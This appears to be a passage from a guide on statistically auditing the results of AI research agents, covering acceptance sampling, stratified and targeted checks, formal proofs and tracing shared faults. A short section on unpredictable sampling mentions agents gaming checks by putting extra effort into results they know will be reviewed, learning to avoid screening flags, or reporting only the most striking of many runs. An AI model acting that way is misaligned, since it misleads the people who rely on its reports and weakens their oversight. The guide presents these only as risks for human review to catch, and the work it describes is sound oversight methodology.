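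Comparing repeated runs catches random mistakes but not those that every run makes. Suppose 10 of 100 analyses are wrong, five because a misleading column name causes the same mistake in every run and five because of random errors. If the agent runs each analysis twice and the laboratory keeps only those where the runs agree, about 90 remain, of which five are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 5.5%. Taking the majority answer from a hundred runs would still leave those five errors. Similarly, in the Stanford experiments, increasing the number of votes on each solution from 16 to 64 did not raise the share of invalid solutions that voting rejected.

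A different model may not misread the same column, so it can find errors that repeated runs of one model miss. On the political-bias task, using GPT-4o alone reduced the number of expert labels needed by 14%, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone reduced it by 8%. When Candès and colleagues trained a program to choose between the two models for each article, the reduction rose to 42%. Some of this gain may have come from better uncertainty scores, which the program also learned to produce from expert labels.

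But models also share errors, because they learn from similar data and receive the same files. In the earlier comparison with human reviewers, pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points far more often than pairs of people did. Nie and colleagues report that a mistake in a draft number theory proof survived 12 rounds of review with two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that human readers had missed it too. OSVERIFY found the mistake, and also found errors in 11 OpenAI preprints that the company's internal models had missed. This suggests that a more systematic search can help even when another opinion does not. The proof is a single case, reported by a group that includes one of its authors, so it does not show how often models share errors.

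A laboratory can look at its own results that reviewers have found to be wrong and count how many a second model had approved. If the model approved 15 of 20 wrong results, its approval is not a good reason to skip a check.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A formal proof is a much stronger signal. The agent writes its argument in a language such as Lean 4, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs.

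If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so a person does not have to read the steps in between. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) explain in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* that someone still has to check that the assumptions describe the world reasonably well and that the conclusion answers the question the scientist asked.

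One of their examples is a box of 50 balls, from which someone has drawn ten black ones. The task is to find the probability that the next ball is also black, given the average share of black balls in similar boxes and how much that share varies. An informal answer can look convincing but hide assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody puts the drawn balls back. In Lean, the agent has to write these assumptions down, so a scientist can reject them.

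Medvedev and colleagues gave this task and three others to two agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. The other tasks concerned the fish in a lake, when to add salt to heating water, and how fast coffee cools. Both agents produced correct answers with accepted proofs for all four. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and a person had to read 16 to 97 of those lines, or 6% to 23% of each proof. In most cases the person reviewed more than one version before accepting one.

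The tasks were simple, and the number of lines understates the work, because the remaining lines contain the scientific judgments and the reader has to understand Lean. Medvedev and colleagues did not compare the time taken with that of an ordinary check.

Formal proof is also less useful for claims that rest on data. No set of measurements proves a general theory, so the agent has to assume a statistical model before Lean can check anything. Lean also accepts the data as the agent enters them. If the agent has swapped the labels on two groups of patients, Lean will accept a valid proof that the wrong group responded to the drug. A laboratory can therefore let Lean replace a person's check of the reasoning, but someone still has to compare the data with the original records and read the assumptions and the conclusion.

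## How many results to check in a batch

The invented laboratory's five random checks a month are too few to show whether its other 495 exploratory results are right. Before relying on the whole batch, the laboratory has to decide how many results to check and how many errors to tolerate. Manufacturers make the same decision using acceptance sampling, a method almost a century old.

### Passing or failing a batch

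A sampling plan consists of two numbers, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. The sample size, *n*, is the number of items an inspector takes from the batch. The acceptance number, *c*, is the largest number of faulty items the sample can contain for the batch to pass. With *n* = 59 and *c* = 0, a laboratory would check 59 randomly chosen results in full and pass the batch only if all 59 were right.

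A bad batch can pass because its errors happen to lie outside the sample. Statisticians call the chance of this the consumer's risk, because in a factory the customer ends up with the faulty goods. A good batch can also fail because one of its few errors is in the sample, and the chance of this is called the producer's risk. In a research laboratory, the same people usually bear both risks.

The operating characteristic curve shows how large these risks are. It plots the chance that a batch passes against the share of the batch that is wrong. If a share *p* is wrong, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors in *n* checks is

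C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up these chances from *k* = 0 to *k* = *c* gives the chance of passing. The table shows four points on the curves of three plans.

| Share of the batch that is wrong | 30 checks, no errors allowed | 59 checks, no errors allowed | 93 checks, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
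| 1% | 74% | 55% | 76% |
| 2% | 55% | 30% | 44% |
| 5% | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

The plan with 59 checks stops 95% of batches in which 5% of the results are wrong, but it also fails 45% of batches in which only 1% are wrong. A plan with 93 checks and one error allowed stops just as many of the worse batches and fails only 24% of the batches with 1% wrong. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes how industrial users choose a quality level that should pass, a level that should fail and an acceptable risk for each, then find the number of checks (*n*) and allowed errors (*c*) that fit.

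Acceptance sampling comes from the Bell telephone company. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to keep defective batches from the customer with as little inspection as possible. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains ready-made plans from the Bell System. In double sampling, an inspector takes a second sample if the first is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the need to assure the quality of war material then gave acceptance sampling a large boost, and the wartime plans evolved into a US military standard.

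The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main civilian scheme, ISO 2859. The third edition of Part 1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 version in January. Users start from an acceptance quality limit, which ISO explains as the highest average percentage of defective items they consider acceptable, and the standard gives them a sample size and an acceptance number. Inspection becomes stricter or lighter depending on the results from earlier batches. ISO lists records and administrative procedures among the possible uses, so the method is not limited to physical goods.

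Part 1 assumes a continuing series of batches from one producer and one process. An agent whose model version and pipeline stay the same for months comes close to this. For the first batch after a model change, Part 2 of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) fits better because it covers isolated batches and short series. A laboratory also has to decide for itself where each batch begins and ends. Under the US agricultural regulation *7 CFR Part 43*, the batch for inspection may differ from the batch for production or shipping. A laboratory that switches models mid-month, for example, should treat that month's results as two batches.

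### What a clean sample shows

The simplest plans allow no errors, and their sample size follows from a short derivation. If a share *p* of the results is wrong, a randomly chosen result is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The laboratory wants a batch this bad to look clean no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

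*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 5%, this is 2.996 divided by 0.0513, or 58.4, so the laboratory needs 59 clean checks.

For small error rates, the formula simplifies to *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. This approximation, called the rule of three, means that after *n* clean checks the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. The next table applies the exact formula and the approximation to the invented laboratory's exploratory results, at four hours per full check.

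| Clean checks | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Rule of three | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 20 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 120 |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 236 |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% | 1,196 |

If five checked results are all correct, almost half of the batch could still be wrong. Even a sample of 30 has only a 45% chance of containing an error if 2% of the results are wrong.

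The 95% describes how the method performs, not how likely this particular batch is to be good. If 5% of the results were wrong, a clean sample of 59 would occur about one time in 20. To estimate how likely the batch is to be good, the laboratory also has to include what it believed about the error rate before checking. Suppose it started from the Beta(2, 18) distribution used earlier, which expresses a guess that 10% of results are wrong. After 59 clean checks, there would still be about a 9% chance that the true error rate is above 5%.

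Checking a sample of 59 results would use almost all of the laboratory's reviewer hours for the month, and the sample would probably contain at least one wrong result. The laboratory assumes that 10% of its exploratory results are wrong, and a batch with that error rate would pass under this plan only 0.2% of the time.

It makes more sense to start from the decision the sample will inform. By the laboratory's figures, spot-checking exploratory results saves time only if more than about 17% of them are wrong (0.5 / (0.3 × 10)). Seventeen checks that find no errors would rule out a rate that high, and would take 68 hours. Certifying that a batch's error rate is below 1% is realistic when each result is quick to check, as with the 10,000 classified cell images in the earlier example. At five minutes per image, the 299 checks needed would take about 25 hours.

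### Small batches and missed errors

The formula treats every check as a draw from an endless supply of results. In a real batch, each check uses up one of the results, so a clean sample also leaves fewer places for errors to hide. If *D* of the *N* results in a batch are wrong, the chance that *n* checks miss all of them is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

This comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. The next table gives the smallest error-free sample that rules out an error rate of 5% or more.

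| Results in the batch | Wrong results at 5% | Clean checks needed | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 31 | 78% |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 45% |
| 500 | 25 | 56 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 | 0.6% |

For the 500 exploratory results, the correction saves only three checks. It saves more when the limit is stricter. To rule out an error rate of 1%, the laboratory would need 225 clean checks instead of 299.

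Laboratories sometimes check a fixed percentage of every batch, but the table shows that this means too few checks for small batches and too many for large ones. Ten per cent of a 40-result batch is four checks, which would miss both wrong results 81% of the time. Ten per cent of a 10,000-result batch is 1,000 checks, about 17 times as many as the 5% limit requires.

Reviewers also miss errors, which pushes the sample size up. If a check catches a share *r* of the errors, a randomly chosen result produces a detected error with probability *rp*, and the formula becomes

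*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *rp*).

If full checks catch 80% of errors, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 74 clean checks instead of 59. In the invented laboratory, those 74 checks would take 296 hours. Spot checks catch only 30% of errors, so they would need a sample of 199, but at half an hour each they would take about 100 hours in total.

Spot checks therefore seem to be less work than the alternative for judging a batch, but this calculation depends heavily on the assumed catch rate. If the true catch rate is 10%, the required sample is 598 results, which is more than the batch contains. The formula also assumes that a spot check is equally likely to catch every error. If recomputing one number can never reveal an unjustified conclusion, no number of such checks will show that the conclusions are sound.

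Reviewers can make the opposite mistake and mark a correct result as wrong. If they do this with 2% of correct results, an error-free batch would fail the 59-check plan 70% of the time. A second person should confirm each supposed error before it counts against the batch. This adds little work because only the supposed errors are rechecked. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 has a separate clause on inspection errors.

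### When many results share a script

When results share a script, the number of checks may not reflect how much a laboratory has learned. Suppose the invented laboratory's 500 exploratory results came from 25 scripts that produced 20 results each. Two of the scripts have a bug that makes all 40 of their results wrong.

A random sample of 60 results from the whole batch would miss all 40 errors only about 0.5% of the time, even though the errors come in groups. But a reviewer who has just understood one script can check its other results more quickly, and may be tempted to choose three scripts and check all 20 results from each. That is also 60 checks, yet it would miss both faulty scripts 77% of the time.

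Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. If reviewers check *m* results from each script, and ρ measures how strongly the results of one script tend to be right or wrong together, then *n* checks are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 60 checks are worth about six. If the results of a script are always all right or all wrong, ρ is 1 and the 60 checks are worth three.

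On the other hand, tracing one wrong result to its script exposes 19 more. The laboratory can use this by sampling scripts instead of results:

1. It lists every script or pipeline that contributed to the batch.
2. It picks one result from each at random and checks it in full, including the code.
3. If a result is wrong, the reviewer finds out whether the cause lies in the shared code or in that analysis alone.

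In the example, this takes 25 checks, or 100 hours. Reviewers who catch 80% of bugs would miss both bugs only 4% of the time, but would miss at least one 36% of the time. Checking only some of the scripts would save little, because the laboratory would have to examine 19 of the 25 to rule out two or more faulty scripts with 95% confidence.

Sampling by script is worse at catching isolated mistakes. Even if 25 checks find no errors, up to 11% of the results could still contain such mistakes. Sampling by script can also miss a bug that affects only some inputs, such as files with missing values. If the agent writes new code for every analysis, the laboratory can group the results by something else they share, such as a dataset, a software library or a set of instructions.

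The number of scripts also matters when a laboratory wants to predict next month's results. A random sample describes this month's batch no matter how the errors cluster, but the agent may use different scripts next month. As evidence about those scripts, the sample is closer to 25 observations than to 500.

### Stopping before the sample is complete

A laboratory that finds one error in 59 checks raises its risk of passing a bad batch if it continues to 93 and passes the batch when no other error turns up. This is true even though a plan of 93 checks with one error allowed meets the 5% limit on its own. A batch in which 5% of the results are wrong has a 4.9% chance of passing after 59 checks and a further 2.6% chance of passing after 93, for a total of 7.5%. In a double sampling plan, the inspector fixes both sample sizes and both acceptance numbers beforehand so that the total stays within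 the limit.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after each check. The laboratory chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk it will tolerate of confusing them. It keeps a running score of how much better the unacceptable rate fits the results so far than the acceptable rate does.

Suppose the invented laboratory calls a batch good if 2% of its results are wrong and bad if 10% are, and accepts a 5% risk of failing a good batch and a 5% risk of passing a bad one. The score starts at zero, and reviewers check the results in random order. Each wrong result raises the score by ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61. Each correct result lowers it by ln(0.98/0.90), or 0.085. The batch passes when the score falls to −2.94 and fails when it rises to 2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05).

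Reviewers don't need to calculate anything as they go, because the laboratory can turn the scores into a short list:

| Errors found | The batch passes at | The batch fails if the latest error came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 checks | – |
| 1 | 55 checks | – |
| 2 | 75 checks | The first 5 checks |
| 3 | 95 checks | The first 25 checks |

A plan with a fixed sample and the same two limits needs 89 checks and allows four errors. Wald's test takes about 54 checks on average when 2% of the results are wrong and about 38 when 10% are. It needs the most checks when the true rate lies in between, averaging 75 to 80 at 5%. A particular batch can take many more, so a laboratory should decide in advance on a maximum number of checks and on what to do if the score is still between the limits at that point.

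The test is most useful when a batch may be either very good or very bad, for instance after a change of model. It would be a poor use of time for the ordinary exploratory results, because the laboratory already believes that about 10% of them are wrong, and confirming this would typically take about 150 hours. The score also treats each check as independent, so reviewers should not check several results from the same script in a row.

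### Ten crystals from a list of 384,870

A well-known audit of AI output used a sample of only ten. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their machine-learning system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. They listed 384,870 of these as stable, meaning they should not break down into other compounds. The paper described an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

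In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) tested whether GNoME's predicted crystals were new. They drew ten entries at random from the stable list and looked for each structure in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a collection of known crystals. They found a match for all ten. The known crystal usually contained some different elements and had higher symmetry than GNoME had predicted.

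The difference in symmetry came from a recurring fault. GNoME's list often gives very similar metals, such as zirconium and hafnium, separate fixed positions in a crystal. This arrangement can look stable in the supporting calculations, which assume a temperature of absolute zero. At the temperatures chemists use to make most of these compounds, the similar atoms would almost certainly mix at random, making the supposedly new crystal a variant of a known one.

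Cheetham and Seshadri had already noticed this fault while reading the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in a smaller GNoME collection. Those entries were not a random sample, so they couldn't be used to estimate how common the fault was. Cheetham and Seshadri then counted symmetry types across the whole stable list. The four most common types all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about a third of the entries. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1%. A laboratory can do the same by having experts look for a shared fault in a few results, then using software to search all the results for signs of it.

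With ten matches out of ten, the zero-error formula gives 95% confidence that at least 74% of the entries on the list have known structure types. The sample is too small to show that nothing on the list is new. If 5% of the entries, or about 19,000 crystals, had an entirely new structure, ten random draws would miss all of them 60% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri wrote that they had yet to find a strikingly novel compound but expected the list to contain some, and they considered the underlying approach sound. Their broader complaint was that they had found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

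Google DeepMind told 404 Media (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*) that it stood by all the claims in the paper. It said that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that reusing known structures with different elements was part of the design. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a BBC report, says the company also argued that small changes in composition can lead to important applications.

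Much of this dispute is about what counts as an error, and checking more results cannot settle that. If a new combination of elements in a known structure counts as a discovery, the ten matches are not failures. A later audit shows how much the definition matters. In *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, Song, Pang and Cheng (2026) used software to compare GNoME's structures with records from 55 databases. Only 3.3% matched a recorded crystal exactly, and 91.0% had a composition that none of the databases contained. However, 45.0% passed the strictest test of novelty, which also excludes any crystal that shares both its symmetry type and its ratio of elements with a known one.

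That 45.0% is hard to reconcile with the earlier sample. If 45% of the entries had no known counterpart, ten entries drawn at random would all have counterparts only about 0.3% of the time. The results probably differ because the software required the same symmetry type, whereas Cheetham and Seshadri looked past the artificial ordering. Only one of their ten cases had the same symmetry type as its match. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can miss an ordered version of a disordered crystal. Here, two chemists checking ten entries could recognise matches that a comparison of the whole list would miss.

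Software is better than manual sampling at finding duplicates. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a December 2025 article in *Chemical & Engineering News*, reports that the mathematician Vitaliy Kurlin and his colleagues found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in the GNoME database. A reviewer who examines one entry cannot tell that another repeats it. A random sample would need about 19,000 crystals to have a 95% chance of including both crystals from at least one pair.

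## Which results to check: random, stratified and targeted samples

Acceptance sampling gives every result in a batch the same chance of being checked. This measures the error rate fairly but finds errors slowly, because most of the results that reviewers check are right. A laboratory that has some idea of which results are doubtful will find more errors by checking those. But it then learns less about the other results, and it can no longer use the errors it finds to estimate the error rate of the whole batch.

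### Thirty checks spent in three ways

Suppose the invented laboratory audits its 500 exploratory results after a change of model. It sets aside 120 hours, enough for 30 full checks. Its automated screen has flagged 100 of them. Unknown to the laboratory, 34 of the flagged results (34%) and 16 of the other 400 (4%) are wrong, 50 errors in all.

| How the laboratory chooses | Flagged results checked | Unflagged results checked | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
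|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 500 | About 6 | About 24 | 3 | 5.5 points |
| Neyman allocation | 11 | 19 | 4.5 | 4.6 points |
| Flagged results only | 30 | 0 | 10 | No estimate |

The true error rate here is 10%, and the standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from it. Checking only flagged results finds more than three times as many errors as checking a random sample, but about a third of the checked results would be wrong, and that share greatly overstates the error rate for the batch. These checks would also find the same errors whether the unflagged results contained 16 errors or 160.

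Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is a form of stratified sampling. The laboratory divides the batch into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, it makes the number of checks in each group proportional to

*N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is its error rate. The square root is zero if a group's results are all right or all wrong, since one check would then settle the matter, and it is largest when half are wrong. The formula gives 47 for the flagged group and 78 for the unflagged one, so the 30 checks divide into 11 and 19. A simple random sample would need about 43 checks to be as precise, or 52 more hours of work.

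The formula requires the error rates that the laboratory is trying to measure, but rough guesses are good enough. If the laboratory guessed 20% and 8% instead of 34% and 4%, it would check 8 flagged and 22 unflagged results, and the standard error would rise only from 4.6 to 4.7 points.

These figures assume that reviewers catch every error, that errors occur independently, and that every check takes four hours. They leave out a small gain in precision from sampling a finite batch. Missed errors would lower the estimates, and shared scripts would make them less precise. There is a 46% chance that the 19 unflagged checks find no errors. That would not show that the unflagged results are sound, because by the formula for clean samples their error rate could still be as high as 15%.

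### Correcting for unequal chances

Under the Neyman plan, a flagged result has an 11% chance of being checked and an unflagged one has a 4.75% chance. If reviewers check 30 results and find four errors among the flagged ones and one among the others, reporting that 5 in 30, or 17%, of all results are wrong would be a mistake, because flagged results are overrepresented in the sample.

The Horvitz–Thompson correction, which dates from 1952, counts each error found as 1 divided by the chance that reviewers would check that result. An error in a flagged result counts as 1/0.11, or 9.1 errors, and one in an unflagged result counts as 1/0.0475, or 21.1. Reviewers found four errors in flagged results and one in an unflagged result, so the estimated total is 4 × 9.1 + 21.1, or about 57 errors, which is 11.5% of the batch.

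The correction also works if each result has its own chance of being checked, such as one that rises with a risk score. The estimate is right on average as long as the laboratory knows all the chances and none is zero, but very small chances make it erratic. If a result with a 0.5% chance is checked and found to be wrong, it counts as 200 errors, which adds 40 percentage points to the estimated error rate for 500 results. The laboratory should therefore set a minimum chance for every result, even one that looks safe.

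The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also needs both to find errors, so that it can recover unpaid tax, and to measure them, so that it can estimate how much tax goes unpaid in total. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS uses separate audits for the two aims. Operational audits target returns that are likely to need a large correction. Research audits examine a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. Only the research audits count towards the estimate of unpaid tax from misreported income.

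The IRS also uses its random research audits to build the risk score that selects returns for operational audits, so the random sample improves the targeting. If a laboratory adjusts its screen using only the flagged results it has checked, it will not learn about the faults the screen misses.

Henderson and colleagues used data from the research audits of 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both recover tax and estimate the average correction. Auditing the returns with the highest predicted corrections recovered a lot of tax, but a model trained on those audits gave a substantially biased estimate of the average. Including even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. Their method divides returns into risk groups, gives riskier groups a higher, known chance of an audit, and uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to account for those chances. It removed the bias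 and recovered a comparable amount of tax, although its estimates varied more.

### Using the AI's own predictions

Machine-learning researchers have developed similar methods that use a model's predictions instead of groups defined by hand. In their experiments, a "label" is a trusted answer, such as a person's classification of an image. In a laboratory, the label would be a reviewer's verdict on a result.

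**Active testing** uses predictions to choose which items people label. In *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), a second model predicts the tested model's error on each item and can learn from each new label. Items with higher predicted error are more likely to be selected. A weighting similar to the Horvitz–Thompson correction then makes the estimated error right on average, though a single estimate can still be far off.

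Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on two simpler sets of images, and about half as many on a harder set with 100 categories. But when Kossen and colleagues trained an image classifier on only 250 pictures and used its own uncertainty to choose the test items, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. Choosing with a random forest, a simpler kind of model, worked best, apparently because its mistakes differed from the classifier's. A laboratory should therefore be wary of using an agent's confidence in its own results to choose which ones people check.

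**Prediction-powered inference** uses predictions in the estimate but chooses the items to check at random. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues start from the model's average prediction for all the items. They then estimate the predictions' average error from a small random sample of labelled items and subtract it. The method gives a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. This holds however poor the model is, provided the labelled items represent the rest. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), a later comparison of methods, confirmed that the intervals are valid and found that an earlier method's intervals were not, except under very strong assumptions.

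The method reduced the number of labels needed to establish a finding by 15% to 60% in six applications. It needed 316 labelled examples instead of 799 to show that a chemical modification of proteins occurs more often in their disordered regions, and 764 instead of 900 for a question about gene activity. Treating the predictions as true gave intervals that missed the right answer in every application.

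The invented laboratory could treat each flag as a prediction that the result is wrong, which gives a predicted error rate of 20%. On average, 30 random checks would show that this is ten points too high and correct the estimate to 10%. But because two flags in three are false alarms, the standard error would be 7.2 points, higher than the 5.5 points the laboratory would get by ignoring the flags.

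*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this problem with a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions. In the example, counting each flag as 0.3 of an error instead of a whole one would lower the standard error to 5.0 points, the same as for a stratified sample of 6 flagged and 24 unflagged results.

**Active statistical inference** uses predictions for both purposes. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, take the model's prediction for every item and correct it wherever a person supplies a label. The estimate of an average is

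(1/*n*) × Σ [*f* + (*Y* − *f*) × ξ/π],

where *n* is the number of items, *f* is the prediction for an item, *Y* is the true answer, and π is the chance that a person labels it. The term ξ is 1 if a person does so and 0 otherwise, so an unlabelled item contributes only its prediction. The most precise estimate comes from making π proportional to the expected size of the model's error. If the laboratory's model predicts a 34% chance of error for flagged results and 4% for the others, this rule makes a flagged result 2.4 times as likely to be checked, which is Neyman's allocation again.

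The confidence intervals are valid for any model when the sample is large. In tests on an election survey, census data and protein structures, Zrnic and Candès needed 70% to 85% fewer labels than a method that used no predictions. They also needed fewer labels than prediction-powered inference, which chooses items at random: 20% to 25% fewer for the survey and the proteins, and more than 60% fewer for the census. When they trained the survey model on only ten examples and did not update it, choosing items by its uncertainty could do worse than choosing at random. Updating the model after every 100 new labels fixed this.

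Researchers have since mostly tried to make the method less dependent on good uncertainty scores. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that poor scores can make estimates noisy and intervals wide, and proposes a more robust way to choose items. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) use the data to learn how to turn the model's uncertainty scores into probabilities of selection. They tested their method on medical images, social science data and proteins.

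None of these experiments involved analyses by research agents. The items were numerous and quick to define. Most of the confidence intervals rely on large samples, so they would be rough with 30 checks that find three or four errors. The invented laboratory would do better with two groups and the Neyman formula for its exploratory results. The newer methods are more useful for cases like the earlier batch of 10,000 cell images, where reviewers can label several hundred.

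### Separating the large items from the sample

Financial auditors also combine targeted and random checks. *AS 1105*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, allows an auditor to examine every item, select specific items or take a sample. Specific items might be all payments above a certain amount, or transactions that look suspicious. The auditor cannot project errors found in these specific items onto the rest of the account. UK rules distinguish the same three approaches, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*.

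A companion standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, explains how to combine them. The auditor first examines every item for which no sampling risk is acceptable, such as one where a single error could exceed the largest misstatement the auditor can tolerate. The auditor can then divide the remaining items into groups of similar items and sample from each. In the standard's example, an auditor samples 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements totaling $3,000. Because the sample is a twentieth of the items, the auditor projects a total of $60,000, then adds any errors from the items examined in full.

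The invented laboratory already checks all 20 of its results for papers and major decisions, which are its large items. If reviewers find two errors among those 20 and estimate that the 500 exploratory results contain 50 errors, the combined estimate is 52 errors in 520 results. The laboratory should not use the 10% error rate among the 20 results as evidence about the exploratory results, even though the two rates happen to match.

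### Making the draw unpredictable

A random sample represents the batch only if the checked results received the same care as the others. A scientist who knows that reviewers will open a particular analysis may look it over first, and an agent that can read the list of selected results may spend more steps on them. Either would make the sample look better than the batch. The laboratory should therefore draw the sample after the results are final and keep the list from the people and agents that produced them.

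Auditors use unpredictability for a similar reason. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, since renumbered, directs them to vary their procedures from year to year, for example by testing accounts they would not otherwise choose by size or risk. The PCAOB has applied the same idea to its own inspections of audit firms. Board member Jeanette Franzel said random selection might improve audits by making inspections harder to anticipate, CFO magazine reported. James Doty, then the chairman, asked whether random selection could also show how widespread deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015).

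Predictable targeting also causes a problem when a laboratory keeps improving its agents. If developers change the instructions until the screen raises fewer flags, they may have removed errors or only taught the agent to avoid the flags. Developers can tell which happened by randomly checking unflagged results, but not from the flagged results alone.

A practical procedure has four steps:

1. The laboratory saves a copy of every result, with its code and data, where neither the scientists nor the agent can change it.
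2. It numbers the results and fixes the groups and the number of checks in each.
3. Someone outside the project draws the numbers, using dice or a random number generator whose starting value nobody knew beforehand, and records the draw.
4. Reviewers check exactly those results, without redrawing a sample that looks inconvenient.

The numbered list has to include everything the laboratory wants to learn about. In PCAOB's example, an auditor looking for purchases that a company failed to record cannot find them by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a laboratory that samples only finished analyses will not discover that an agent ran ten versions and reported only the most striking. To detect this, it has to sample from the logs of all runs.

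If reviewers cannot check a selected result because the agent did not save its code, they should not replace it with one that is easier to check, since results without code may be wrong more often. The auditing standard suggests assuming that the missing items are wrong and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the auditor should look for another way to examine them.

### Splitting the budget

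After setting aside the results that need a full check in any case, a laboratory can start by splitting its remaining checks evenly between a random sample of the whole class and results with a high risk of error. Zrnic and Candès use a similar default, giving equal weight to uncertainty and uniform random selection, but tune the mixture when they have past data.

With 30 checks, the invented laboratory would draw 15 results from all 500 and another 15 from the flagged group. On average, reviewers would check 18 flagged results and 12 unflagged ones, and find 6.6 errors. If the laboratory estimates each group's error rate separately and weights the rates by group size, the standard error is about 5.0 points. The simple random sample does worse on both measures, finding three errors with a standard error of 5.5 points. Neyman allocation is slightly more precise but finds about two fewer errors.

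To include the 15 targeted results in its estimate, the laboratory has to draw them at random from the flagged group. If reviewers instead pick the results that look worst, they may find more errors, but they have to leave those results out. The estimate would then use only the 15 random checks and have a standard error of nearly 8 points.

The split should then depend on the value of finding an individual error. By the laboratory's earlier figures, a full check of a flagged exploratory result takes four hours and saves only 2.7 on average (0.34 × 0.8 × 10). Those checks serve to measure the error rate and detect shared faults, so the Neyman split is the better choice. If the same error rate applied to flagged results that guide experiments, where an error wastes 200 hours, each full check would save 54 hours on average, so most of the budget should go to flagged results.

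The share of checks chosen at random should rise after a change to the model, the pipeline or the screen, because nobody yet knows which errors the flags miss. It can fall again once several months of random checks have found few errors among unflagged results, but it should never reach zero. The invented laboratory upgrades 28 of its 80 experiment results from spot checks to full checks each month. It could begin by choosing 14 at random from all 80, then choosing another 14 with the highest stakes or the most doubtful spot checks.

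## What to do when a check finds an error

In a typical month, the invented laboratory fully checks 28 of the results that guide experiments. At an error rate of 10%, those checks will find about two wrong results. Reviewers can correct those two, but the other 52 results get only a spot check, and some may be wrong for the same reason. The laboratory has to find them, and then decide whether to check the whole class more thoroughly from now on.

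### Tracing an error to other results

The response has six steps:

1. The laboratory holds the batch, so that nobody uses its unchecked results until someone has found the cause.
2. A second person confirms the error, and the reviewer classifies it as isolated, such as a mistyped cut-off, or as a shared fault.
3. For a shared fault, the laboratory lists every result that used the same script, data file, instructions or model version. The list includes earlier batches and any later work that relied on those results.
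4. Reviewers recheck the listed results for the fault.
5. The laboratory corrects or withdraws the wrong ones and tells everyone who used them.
6. It resets the tier, which means deciding how thoroughly to check this class in future.

Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent recommended the wrong gene for an experiment. The script had joined two files by row order instead of patient number, so it matched some patients with other patients' measurements. According to the logs, 12 analyses over three months used the script. Checking all 12 in full would take 48 hours. Instead, a scientist fixes the script and reruns the analyses, and five of the results change. Reviewers fully check those five, which takes 20 hours. The rerun shows that this error didn't affect the other seven results, but they could still contain other errors.

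If the cause is unclear, reviewers can check a few more results from the same script. Suppose 20 analyses used it and ten are wrong, including the one already found. Five random checks among the other 19 would miss all nine remaining errors about 2% of the time. If only three of the 20 were wrong, five checks would miss both remaining errors about half the time. The laboratory should also trace which results used the same data file, because scripts with no code in common can misread the same file.

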